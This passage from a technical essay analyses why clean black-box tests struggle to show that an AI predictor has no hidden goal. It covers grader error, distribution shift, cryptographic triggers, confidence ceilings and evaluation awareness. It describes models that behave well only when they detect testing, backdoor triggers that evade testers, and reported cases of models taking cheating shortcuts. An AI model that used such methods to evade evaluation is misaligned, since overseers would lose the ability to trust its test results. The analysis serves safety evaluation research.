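so 1 means full effort and 0 means no better than chance. They gave eight models tasks such as building the tallest possible tower from blocks whose heights the models had to measure. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most didn't use their full abilities. Everitt and colleagues point out that they tested only the goal in the prompt. A low score could even result from a competing goal, such as a trained preference for short answers.

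*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu, 2024) proposed a definition of goal-directedness that is simpler to compute and tried it in toy decision problems. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Chiappetta and Mahari's Functional Intentionality Test, which scores whether a system keeps to a stable goal despite ambiguity, distraction and attempts to redirect it. Purely reactive systems get the lowest score for purpose. A predictor that returns one number and keeps no memory between queries would probably get that score whether or not its weights contained a goal.

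Experiments by Arghal and colleagues illustrate how behaviour can mislead an observer. They had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, find its way to a target square in a grid. One version of the grid contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had simply learned from its training data that keys go with progress in games, though an observer might infer that it wanted keys.

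A separate network, trained to read the model's internal activations, reconstructed a rough map of where the model represented itself and the target. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong for the real grid were right for this map. More than half of the apparent failures could therefore be competent steps based on a mistaken picture of the grid. The evidence is only a correlation, because changing the activations didn't reliably change the model's behaviour. Still, a black-box tester would see only the wrong moves and couldn't tell mistaken beliefs from a different goal.

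### Consequence-invariance

Bengio and colleagues approach the problem from the other side, by defining how a predictor answers when it favours no outcome. Their 2026 paper gives a formal version of the consequence invariance they require of training. Imagine relabelling the possible futures, so that one outcome takes the place of another, while the past and all the starting probabilities stay the same. A predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives the relabelled question the same answer as the original:

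Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

Q(y | x) is the predictor's answer for statement y in context x, and σ is any relabelling of this kind. If the evidence doesn't distinguish between two futures, the predictor must give the same answer for both.

The main example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line each turn. The predictor publishes a probability that the next step will be to the right. If that probability is between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the real chance of a step to the right. Every such forecast is accurate, so a predictor could steer the marker indefinitely without a grader finding a mistake.

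A predictor can steer toward +5 by publishing 3/4 whenever the marker is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above. Swapping left and right is a valid relabelling here, so a consequence-invariant predictor that publishes 3/4 at −3 must publish 1/4 at +3. The steering predictor publishes 3/4 at both positions, so two queries are enough to expose it. A predictor that steers toward zero would pass, because pulling right from −3 and left from +3 is symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit and show that the loophole closes if the positions form a ring and the marker gets a random offset, because then no position is special.

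A valid relabelling has to preserve the logic of the whole world, and the tester has to find one that maps the event in question to a different outcome. This is rarely easy for elections and markets. Bengio and colleagues therefore present the property as a specification and say it is not a practical black-box test.

Passing and failing are also poor guides to whether a predictor has a goal. A useless predictor that answers 1/2 to everything is consequence-invariant, so it passes. A predictor with no goal can fail just because its errors are lopsided, and an untrained network almost certainly will. Bengio and colleagues therefore require consequence invariance of the training process instead. As they concede, black-box behaviour can hardly certify that training meets this requirement, because the finished predictor is only one result of training and its answers don't show how training would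 have treated the alternatives.

### Grading a single answer

Without a usable symmetry, testers have to judge the answers themselves. A predictor might give a proposed action a 1% chance of causing harm when the correct figure on the evidence is 2%. Nobody can calculate the correct figure exactly, and both figures are compatible with the action causing harm or not. Over 100 similar actions, the expected number of harms is one or two, which is too small a difference to notice. The difference starts to stand out from chance at about 1,000 actions, when the expected number is 10 or 20. Even then, the tester has shown only that the estimates are too low, which could result from skewed records rather than a goal.

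Graders will inevitably miss some failures. If they miss a fraction m, they notice failures at a rate of p(1 − m), and a test in which they notice none puts an upper limit on that product. At 95% confidence, the limit on the failure rate itself is therefore

p < 3 / (n(1 − m)).

If a billion queries turn up no failures, graders who catch every failure could rule out failure rates above 3 in a billion. Graders who miss half of the failures could only rule out rates above 6 in a billion, and graders who miss 99% could only rule out rates above 3 in 10 million. Graders who can't recognise the failures at all couldn't rule out any failure rate, however long the test runs.

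The tester also has to know m. Testers can estimate it by planting known failures among the answers and counting how many the graders catch. If the graders catch all 300 of 300 planted failures, the usual bound puts m below 1% at 95% confidence. But that bound covers only the kinds of failure the testers thought to plant, and a steering answer that looks just like an honest mistake could be much harder to catch.

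False alarms may be an even bigger obstacle. If graders wrongly flag one honest answer in 10,000, a billion queries will produce about 100,000 false alarms. Checking them at an hour each would take one reviewer about 50 years. Any unexplained case might be a real failure, so the test isn't clean until reviewers have explained them all. If they explained none, the tester could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 10,000, a limit more than 30,000 times weaker than the original 3 in a billion. Explaining 99% would still leave 1,000 cases and a limit of about 1 in a million. Graders could raise fewer false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but they would then miss more real failures.

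If testers counted every serious error as a failure, honest mistakes would probably produce failures in every long test. The test would then measure the predictor's general accuracy and couldn't show that harm from goals is much rarer than harm from ordinary error. Counting every error would make grading easier, though, because testers wouldn't have to judge causes, and users do care about harm from honest mistakes.

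### What counts as one trial

The bound also depends on what the tester counts as a single trial. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues restrict their argument to harms that require either many coordinated errors or very large ones, and so are unlikely to follow from one mistaken answer. In their example, a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users, or 10,000 in all, to cause severe harm on a large scale.

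If the harmful pattern spans 10,000 queries, a billion queries provide only 100,000 trials. A run with no failures then rules out rates above about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per pattern, which sounds much less impressive than 3 × 10⁻⁹ per query.

| Queries in one pattern | Trials in a billion queries | Limit per pattern at 95% confidence | Time to reach 3 × 10⁻⁹ per pattern, at a billion queries a day |
|---|---|---|---|
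| 1 | 1 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 day |
| 100 | 10 million | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 100 days |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 27 years |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻³ | 2,700 years |

Using the larger unit doesn't make any particular amount of use harder to justify, because the number of trials falls by the same factor as the limit on the failure rate rises. A trillion queries contain 100 million patterns of 10,000 queries each, and at the limits in the table, the expected number of failures is 3,000 in either unit. It would be a mistake to quote the per-query figure as the chance of a catastrophe.

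A billion queries amount to 100,000 trials only if the testers run complete patterns. For the chatbot, they would have to simulate groups of users whose conversations develop over weeks and respond to what the chatbot said earlier. A billion unrelated questions might contain no complete patterns, and so provide no trials.

Coordination helps the tester in one way, because it leaves more evidence. If the predictor gives 10,000 actions a 1% chance of harm when the correct figure is 2%, about 200 of them will cause harm instead of the expected 100, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance. But the tester has to know which 10,000 answers belong together. If those answers are mixed into a billion others that correctly average 1%, the extra 100 harms will be undetectable, because the expected total is 10 million and chance alone moves it by about 3,000 either way.

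For some uses, one query is still the right unit. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to advise researchers, who might ask whether a particular design is safe to run and then act on that single answer.

At the other extreme, the 2026 paper's formal definition of a dangerous predictor covers the predictor's entire deployment. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using its guarded answers raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with withholding every answer. The log-odds of an event with probability P are log(P/(1 − P)), so raising the chance of harm from 1% to 2% adds about 0.70. The definition measures the combined effect of the answers because many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk. It doesn't mention goals, so applying it doesn't require finding one.

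With this unit, however, a whole deployment is only one trial. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of the harm is below 1%, testers would have to simulate about 300 complete deployments without seeing the harm. For a predictor that will answer a trillion queries, that again comes to 300 trillion test queries.

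## Why clean test results may not hold in use

The rule that n clean tests exclude failure rates above about 3/n assumes that testers draw their inputs from the same distribution the predictor will encounter in use. If they draw from another distribution, the limit applies only to that distribution.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow and whose owner lives in a snowy region. Suppose the car completed 3 million test trips without a failure, and one in 1,000 of those trips was snowy. At 95% confidence, its failure rate on trips like the test trips is below one in a million. But only about 3,000 of the trips were in snow, so the failure rate that matters to the owner, the rate in snow, could be as high as one in 1,000, which is a thousand times higher.

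The same reasoning works for any mismatch. Sort the inputs into kinds, and let tᵢ be the share of kind i in the tests and uᵢ its share in use. The limit on the failure rate in use is then

(3/n) × the largest value of uᵢ/tᵢ.

If some kind of input occurs in use but never in the tests, the ratio of its frequency in use to its frequency in the tests is infinite, and the tests provide no evidence about failures on that kind of input.

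For ordinary software, this problem is tedious but manageable. Testers can list the conditions that might matter, test the rare ones more heavily and reweight the results to match real use, then reweight them again when the users change. They may overlook a condition, such as snow, but the program's response to it doesn't depend on whether anyone is running a test.

### Behaviour that depends on the situation

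A trained predictor might respond to the features that make a test different from real use. For example, test questions tend to be tidier than real ones and often have known answers.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with an agent that has to cross lava on a small grid. Blue guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in use. Three kinds of agent would all behave safely in the tests. A robust agent avoids lava with or without guardrails. A fragile agent navigates by the guardrails and fails when they are missing. A conditional agent also has the goal of saving steps, so it takes the safe path where guardrails are dense and a risky shortcut where they aren't.

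Only the conditional agent has anything like a hidden goal. The fragile agent would be a counterexample to a claim about failure rates, but not to a claim that the system has no goals. Santos-Grueiro's formal result applies to both agents because a tester sees the same behaviour from each.

The result assumes that testers observe a finite set of interactions, that the system's behaviour can depend on cues that correlate with testing, and that two hypotheses about the system agree on every tested interaction but differ elsewhere. Both hypotheses then predict the same test results, so no behavioural test can tell them apart.

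The argument depends mostly on the third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro used ordinary supervised training to fine-tune a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt clearly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when it didn't. The result shows that such systems can exist, but not how often they arise when nobody is trying to build them.

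Running more tests under the same conditions doesn't help, because both hypotheses predict the same results for those tests too. The system also doesn't need any concept of a test, since the conditional agent only has to respond to blue tiles.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can differ between tests and use:

V ≤ √(2I).

V is the largest difference between testing and real use in the probability of any response or set of responses. I is how much information the available cues carry about which setting the system is in, measured in nats (a fair coin toss carries 0.69). If the cues carry no information, the system can't behave differently in the two settings. However, the limit on V is hard to use because it depends on the square root of I. To guarantee that no probability differs by more than one in a million, testers would have to reduce I to 5 × 10⁻¹³ nats, which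 would require tests that copy real use almost perfectly.

### How far off an estimate can be

Srivastava quantifies the harm a rare trigger can do. A test input contains the trigger with probability ε, and an input in use contains it with probability δ. Each answer has a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 is harmless. L is the gap between the average loss on inputs with the trigger and on inputs without it. L is 1 if every answer to a triggered input has loss 1 and every other answer has loss 0. A passive tester draws m inputs from the test distribution and uses the answers to estimate the average loss in use.

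The proof compares a safe model with one that differs from it only when the trigger is present. Their average losses in use differ by at least δL. With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of the m inputs contains the trigger. The two models' answers then look the same, so the tester has to give the same estimate for both. Any single estimate is at least δL/2 away from one of the two true values. If a coin toss decides which model the tester gets, the estimate is that far off at least half the time. For at least one of the models, the expected error is therefore at least

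(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

If m × ε is at most 1/6, the last factor is at least 5/6, so the expected error is at least (5/24) × δ × L.

Suppose the trigger appears in one test query in a billion (ε = 10⁻⁹) but one real query in 100 (δ = 0.01). Let L be 1 and the number of test queries, m, be 100 million. Then m × ε is 0.1, and the expected error is at least 5/24 × 0.01, or about 0.002. The tests have only about a 10% chance of including the trigger. If they come out clean, a tester who trusted the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below 3 in 100 million. The lower bound on the expected error is about 70,000 times larger.

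A longer test would eventually fix this, since three billion queries would include the trigger with 95% probability. But if the trigger never appears under test conditions, ε is zero and the minimum error stays at δL/4, or 0.0025 here, however many queries the tester runs.

Srivastava proves a separate, much weaker limit for testers who choose each query based on earlier answers. Their worst-case expected error is at least (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is at least 7εL/32 when mε is no more than 1/8. In the example, this limit is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, roughly ten million times smaller than the limit for passive testers. The proof places triggers at random across all possible inputs, so any query the tester chooses has the same probability ε of containing one. On average, triggers are then as rare in use as in testing, so δ doesn't appear in the formula.

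Srivastava's construction makes a trigger that is common in use but that testers still miss, even when they choose their queries. It requires whoever supplies the real inputs to have information the testers lack. The construction relies on trapdoor one-way functions, which are infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, and the model misbehaves when applying the function to the second part gives the first. Someone with the key can make every real input a trigger. Testers who have no key and can't run the function themselves have almost no chance of producing one.

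This construction looks artificial for a predictor, because nobody would hold a key to a goal that arose by accident in training. But there are weaker versions of the same advantage. Testers can't write a realistic query about an event that hasn't happened yet. A guardrail also receives its queries from the AI agents it is supposed to check, and a capable agent might discover which kinds of proposal get low harm estimates.

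All these limits concern the worst case. Srivastava constructs models that defeat the tester and notes that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models contain such triggers.

### Absent abilities and absent goals

A related result in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) concerns tests meant to show that a model lacks an ability. The paper represents an agent by the inputs it can tell apart. A person with normal sight can pretend to be colour-blind by answering as though red and green were the same, but a colour-blind person can't fake normal sight, because they will give the same answer for a red card and a green card that look identical to them.

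Mahran proves a general version of this. A model that draws every distinction its examiner draws can imitate any agent that sees no more than the examiner does. A model that doesn't distinguish two inputs the examiner distinguishes will fail once the examiner tests both. Tests can therefore show that a model draws a distinction, but they can't show that it doesn't unless the model cooperates. Trying harder to get the model to reveal its abilities doesn't change this. A more discerning examiner can catch an inexact imitation but still can't detect an exact one from behaviour alone.

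Mahran's theorems are about abilities, so applying them to goals is an analogy, though part of it holds up well. A predictor with a hidden goal could answer every test query honestly, and its record would then match that of a goal-free predictor exactly. It would need to be able to work out the honest answers, which its training is designed to teach it to do. Assuming that a predictor would cooperate by revealing any goal it had doesn't help much, because that assumes most of what the tests were supposed to show.

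The analogy is weaker when a test does find something. A model that reliably tells red from green certainly has that ability, but an answer that favours one outcome may come from a goal or from skewed records, as with the election forecaster.

Hidden goals also differ from hidden abilities in a way that helps the tester. An ability can stay hidden forever, but a goal that does harm has to change at least one real answer. If the goal never shows in tests, the predictor must be responding to some difference between tests and use. Mahran's framework assumes that an agent gives the same response to any two inputs it can't tell apart. So if the predictor can't tell a test query from a real one, a goal that corrupts the real answer will corrupt the test answer too. Making tests more like real use can therefore help expose a hidden goal, but it would not expose an ability that the model never uses.

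### The ceiling on confidence

A *test-passing goal* is one that never shows under test conditions but can show in use. Even a small prior probability of such a goal limits how confident clean tests can make us that a predictor has no goals.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that a predictor has no goals, a 5% chance that it has a goal that shows once per million queries in both tests and use, and a 5% chance that it has a test-passing goal. Assume for now that the queries are independent and that graders recognise every answer a goal affects.

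To update on a clean run of n queries, the assessor multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the chance of a clean run under it, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The chance of a clean run is 1 for both a goal-free predictor and one with a test-passing goal, and (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ for a predictor whose goal shows once per million queries.

After ten million clean queries, (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ is about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.000045. The three products are 0.90, 0.0000023 and 0.05, so confidence that the predictor is goal-free is

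0.90 / (0.90 + 0.0000023 + 0.05) ≈ 0.947.

| Clean queries | Goal-free | Goal showing once per million queries | Test-passing goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 million | 0.929 | 0.019 | 0.052 |
| 3 million | 0.945 | 0.003 | 0.052 |
| 10 million | 0.947 | 0.000002 | 0.053 |
| 1 billion | 0.947 | effectively 0 | 0.053 |

The tests have almost ruled out the goal they could detect. But the goal that would pass the tests is now slightly more probable than before, because some of the probability that the other goal lost has shifted to it.

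To get the general formula, let g be the prior probability that the predictor is goal-free, v that it has a goal the tests can reveal, and h that it has a test-passing goal. Let cₙ be the chance that a predictor with a revealable goal passes n tests. After n clean tests, confidence in goal-freeness is

g / (g + v × cₙ + h).

As n grows, cₙ falls toward zero and confidence rises toward a ceiling of

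g / (g + h).

Clean tests never change the ratio of g to h, because a clean result is certain under both hypotheses. In the example, the odds stay at 18 to 1 even after a billion clean queries.

To reach final confidence C, an assessor needs h to be at most g(1 − C)/C before testing starts. If g is 0.90, h must be below about 0.009 for 99% confidence and below about 0.0009 for 99.9%. If the assessor will accept only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, h must be below about nine in ten million.

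A goal that shows only very rarely in tests has nearly the same effect as one that never shows. If a goal shows once per trillion test queries, there is a 99.999% chance that it won't show in ten million of them. A longer run will eventually reveal the goal, but until the number of tests approaches a trillion, the assessor should count such a goal as part of h.

A different kind of test can raise the ceiling. Suppose testers find a way to make their queries look more like real use, and this would expose a share s of what were previously test-passing goals. If the new tests also come out clean, the ceiling becomes

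g / (g + (1 − s)h).

If the new tests would expose half of the goals, the ceiling rises from 0.947 to 0.973, which no number of the old tests could achieve. Raising it to 0.999 would require exposing about 98% of them. This share, s, is difficult to estimate. Testers could plant goals in practice models, but this has the same weakness as planting failures to check the graders.

The ceiling also affects the chance of failure. Suppose a test-passing goal, if there is one, corrupts one real answer in 100. After ten million clean queries, the assessor should put the chance that the next real answer is corrupt at 0.053 × 0.01, or about one in 1,900. The 3/n rule would have given a failure rate below 3 in 10 million.

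### How often AI models recognise tests

The prior probability that an AI system has a goal but still passes the tests depends partly on whether such systems can tell tests from real use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness and have measured it in language models.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mix of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The models answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether its purpose was to get a useful result or to assess the model. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

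The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest. Anthropic's models went from 0.76 to 0.89 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83. The real transcripts Li and colleagues used came from public sources and probably don't match any company's actual traffic. The scores also partly reflect writing style. Every model checked for this effect rated transcripts written by Anthropic's Claude as more like real use than those written by other models, and the writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in ratings.

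These scores measure what models can do when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, provided that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. Mahran's argument also applies here, so a high score is good evidence that a model can recognise tests, but a low score is poor evidence that it can't.

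Another approach is to count how often models mention in their written reasoning that they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extremely low rate, but treats it as a lower bound because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Rates vary a lot with the model and the test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which stated recognition rose from 20% to 80% during training.

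In the system card it published with Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did. Judging by its internal activity, the model also appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use, although the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. Anthropic described the rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and noted that the model did not always put this awareness into words.

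Figures for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. In this audit, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings linked treating the situation as a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema notes that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or whether for better or worse.

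A small experiment suggests that a model's behaviour can change a lot when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results on a task that tempts models to cheat by taking a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The comparison used a single task and took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. It also doesn't show how the model behaves when it works out for itself that it is being tested. Still, a tester who ran only the version with the extra sentence would have underestimated Fable 5.2's rate of cheating without it by a factor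 of about five.

Developers already discount some test results for this reason. Anthropic said it didn't publish full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often stated that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic didn't trust the model's behaviour in those tests to represent what it would do in a real situation.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats misalignment that appears only in some contexts separately from pervasive misalignment. It considers unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment very unlikely. For the context-dependent kind, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. This is roughly what one would expect from the ceiling, since ordinary tests are much better at finding a problem that shows up everywhere.

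These figures show that current language models can often recognise tests, and that at least one changes its behaviour a lot when told about a test. None of the figures is an estimate of h, and the models come from the kind of training that the designers of the Scientist AI want to avoid.

### Whether a predictor would have any reason to differ

The designers could object that a predictor should have no reason to behave differently in a test, because it keeps no memory between queries and its training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that without such a reward, nothing directly steers training toward dangerous predictors, which they expect to be rare in any case.

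A lack of memory wouldn't prevent a predictor from recognizing tests or coordinating its errors. The models in Li and colleagues' study identified tests from a single transcript, and a predictor could do the same from a single query. If the network's weights contained a rule that lowered harm estimates whenever a query looked real, every copy would apply that rule to every query. Mahran's proof assumes that the model carries nothing over from one test to the next, and the imitation still succeeds.

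A good predictor will probably be able to recognise tests, because its job is to assign accurate probabilities to questions about the world, and whether a query came from a tester is one such question. This ability is harmful only if something in the network uses it to decide when to give a dishonest answer.

The objection therefore depends on the premise that no step of training favoured a predictor because of its effects, and that a goal is very unlikely to arise without such pressure. Bengio and colleagues' formal bound depends on similar assumptions. The premise would be harder to defend for the stopgap version of the predictor, which would start from a language model that may already recognise tests and change its behaviour in response.

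If the premise is true, h could be very small. An assessor who had good reason to set h at one in a million, and gave the predictor a 95% prior chance of being goal-free, would have a ceiling of about 0.999999. The formula for the ceiling would be the same, but the argument about training would have raised its value, which testing can't do. Clean test results can't confirm that argument, because a predictor with a test-passing goal would produce them too.

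Developers could weaken the premise by how they respond to failed tests. If they discard a predictor that shows a goal and train another in the same way, the odds that a predictor that passes is goal-free remain 18 to 1. If they keep adjusting the training until the failures stop, they may have removed the goal or only stopped it from showing in the tests. Choosing among versions by the effects of their answers would also break the rule of consequence invariance, so testers would have to keep evidence of those effects out of the selection.

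The lack of memory does, however, give testers one advantage. If a predictor's answer depends only on the query it receives, testers can copy queries at random from real use, and the predictor has no way to treat the copies differently. This is harder with a chatbot, whose conversations include its own earlier replies. Williams and colleagues proposed in 2025 that testers take real conversations and have the model under test rewrite the last reply. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the original model explained 8% to 11% of the variation in ratings even after the new model had regenerated the last nine messages. A query to the predictor needn't contain earlier replies, so an exact copy avoids this problem.

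Suppose testers copy 3 million real queries and find no corrupted answer. At 95% confidence, they can rule out any goal that affected more than one in a million of the queries people were sending at the time. A goal could still go undetected if its trigger appears only later, when new users arrive or the world changes. This is a particular problem for the predictor that advises on superintelligent agents. Its most important queries would be about whether a finished design is safe to run, and testers can't copy those from real use until someone has such a design.

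## How prior confidence and clean tests combine

Test-passing goals put a ceiling on what clean results can achieve. Even without such goals, a clean run can't raise confidence much if the assessor expected it anyway. By Bayes' rule, the assessor's confidence in a claim after a clean run is

prior confidence × (chance of a clean run if the claim is true) / (overall chance of a clean run).

Passing the tests can multiply confidence in a claim by at most one over the overall chance of passing, because the chance of passing if the claim is true is at most 1. Suppose an assessor gives a demanding claim a probability of 10% and thinks the system has a 90% chance of passing its tests. If it passes, confidence in the claim can rise to at most 0.10/0.90, or about 11%.

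Littlewood and Strigini worked out what this means for a program that must have a median time to failure of a million hours, so that it has an even chance of running that long. The program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure. An observer with no prior beliefs would give it even odds of only another 1,000 hours, so they asked what someone would have to believe beforehand to think that it met the requirement. They described the observer's beliefs about the failure rate with a gamma distribution, a family of curves whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. After t₀ clean hours, the chance of a further t clean hours is

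((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

Many pairs of a and b give the program a 50% chance of running for a million hours after 1,000 clean hours of testing. If a is 0.11 and b is 837.2, the observer gave it a 45.8% chance before seeing any tests, so the clean hours added only about 4 percentage points. If a is 0.5 and b is 332,333, the observer started at 49.9%, and the clean hours added only about 0.1 percentage points.

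An exception occurs when b is 1 and a is about 0.1. The observer then starts at only 25%, and a clean test doubles this to 50%. This observer also gave the program an even chance of failing during the test. They thought it was either rather bad or extremely good, and the clean test made the bad possibility much less likely. Assessors can express such a belief more directly by giving some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero.

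### The probability that a system is fault-free

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a system "possibly perfect" if it might never have a critical failure, however much it is used. This means it might have no faults that cause critical failures. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim it had no faults. That claim was at least conceivable for the backup, which is hard-wired and much simpler.

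Suppose the main system fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the backup has a fault. The chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, even if a faulty backup fails every time the main system does. Engineers can multiply these two numbers because whether the backup has a fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives. They can't multiply two failure rates this way, because a demand that makes one system fail is probably a hard one, so the other system is more likely to fail on it too. Littlewood and Rushby still add a term for problems common to both systems, such as a mistake in the safety requirements.

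A probability of being fault-free is also more useful for long-run claims. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, split the chance of surviving T uses into two parts. If θ is the probability that the system is fault-free, the chance of no failure is

θ + (1 − θ) × (chance that a faulty system survives T uses).

This is at least θ, however large T is. The chance of survival based on a failure rate alone shrinks toward zero as use accumulates. The table gives that chance for Bertolino and Strigini's three examples and for the predictor with a trillion queries.

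| System | Uses over its lifetime | Failure rate 10⁻³ per use | Failure rate 10⁻⁷ per use | Failure rate 10⁻⁹ per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection system | 60 | 0.94 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 |
| Flight-critical system on 400 airliners | 3.6 million | about 0 | 0.70 | 0.996 |
| Critical system in a million cars | 3 billion | about 0 | about 0 | 0.05 |
| Predictor | 1 trillion | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

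An assessor who was 90% confident that any of these systems was fault-free could be at least 90% confident that it would never fail. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, add that this confidence carries over to a new setting if the range of inputs and the required responses stay the same. A failure rate doesn't carry over, because it depends on the operational profile.

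Testing still matters, because θ doesn't measure how likely the system is to fail if it does have a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine flight software that is 90% likely to be fault-free but would fail on 1% of flights if it weren't. Few people would accept that. Bertolino and Strigini mention two real cases. The first Space Shuttle software had a fault that prevented its computers from synchronising in more than 1% of start-ups, and the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had one that was certain to destroy the mission. A single realistic test would have exposed the Ariane fault.

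The claim that a predictor is goal-free has much the same form, because it is about the whole system and requires the rate of answers corrupted by a goal to be exactly zero. An assessor who is 90% confident that the claim is true can be at least 90% confident that no goal will corrupt any of the next trillion answers. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, defines perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment. Similarly, the predictor whose goal responds only to a particular string counts as goal-free only as long as nobody sends that string.

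The resemblance is weaker in the evidence available. Littlewood and Rushby have in mind an extremely simple system that engineers have analysed extensively, whereas a capable predictor is a very large trained network. Bertolino and Strigini also allow claims about a single kind of failure in a more complicated program, if a formal proof or rigorous checks rule that failure out. The claim that a predictor has no goals is similarly narrow, since it allows honest mistakes, but it would need a comparable argument about the network. Unlike an ordinary software fault, a hidden goal may not show in tests, or may cause failures that graders don't recognise.

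### Conservative Bayesian inference

To update on a clean run, an assessor ordinarily needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could justify so many numbers. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then uses whichever prior fits those beliefs and leads to the worst conclusion.

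Engineers often establish a strong claim with high confidence and then treat a weaker one as certain. Bishop and colleagues examined whether this shortcut can be justified. Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the failure rate per demand is below y. Without any tests, the worst-case prior puts probability 1 − x on a failure rate of y and probability x on certain failure. The chance that the next demand fails is then x + y − xy. To use one in 1,000 as a conservative estimate of that chance, the assessor must be 99.91% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000.

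A few clean tests help a lot, because a system that nearly always fails would not have passed them. Before testing, an assessor who is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.0005 must allow for a 0.0105 chance of failure on the next demand. After 50 demands without a failure, that chance drops to 0.00057. It can never fall below 0.0005, because the worst-case prior puts the whole 99% on a failure rate of exactly 0.0005. Giving some probability to a failure rate of zero removes this floor.

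The simplest version has only one prior belief, the probability θ that the system is fault-free. The assessor wants to know how confident to be that the failure rate is below some bound b. The worst-case prior puts the remaining probability, 1 − θ, at b itself. A lower failure rate would satisfy the claim, and a higher one would be easier for the tests to rule out. After n clean tests, the assessor's confidence is therefore at least

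θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ).

This is a special case of a theorem that Salako and Zhao (2022) use as their starting point in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*.

Suppose θ is 0.9 and the bound is one failure in 10,000 demands. After 30,000 clean tests, (1 − b)ⁿ is about e⁻³, or 0.0498, and confidence is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.0498) ≈ 0.994.

The tests have reduced the assessor's doubt from 10% to about 0.6%. Now suppose the bound is one in a billion and the predictor passes ten million tests. A predictor that failed once in a billion queries would have a 99% chance of passing them all, so (1 − b)ⁿ is 0.990 and confidence is

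0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.990) ≈ 0.901.

This test was more than 300 times as long but raised confidence by only a tenth of a percentage point, to 0.901.

The table gives the number of clean tests needed to reach a given confidence that the failure rate is below b. A stronger prior reduces this number by less than one might expect.

| Prior confidence that the system is fault-free | For 99% confidence | For 99.9% confidence | For 99.9999% confidence |
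|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.8/b | 9.1/b | 16.0/b |
| 0.5 | 4.6/b | 6.9/b | 13.8/b |
| 0.9 | 2.4/b | 4.7/b | 11.6/b |
| 0.99 | almost none | 2.3/b | 9.2/b |

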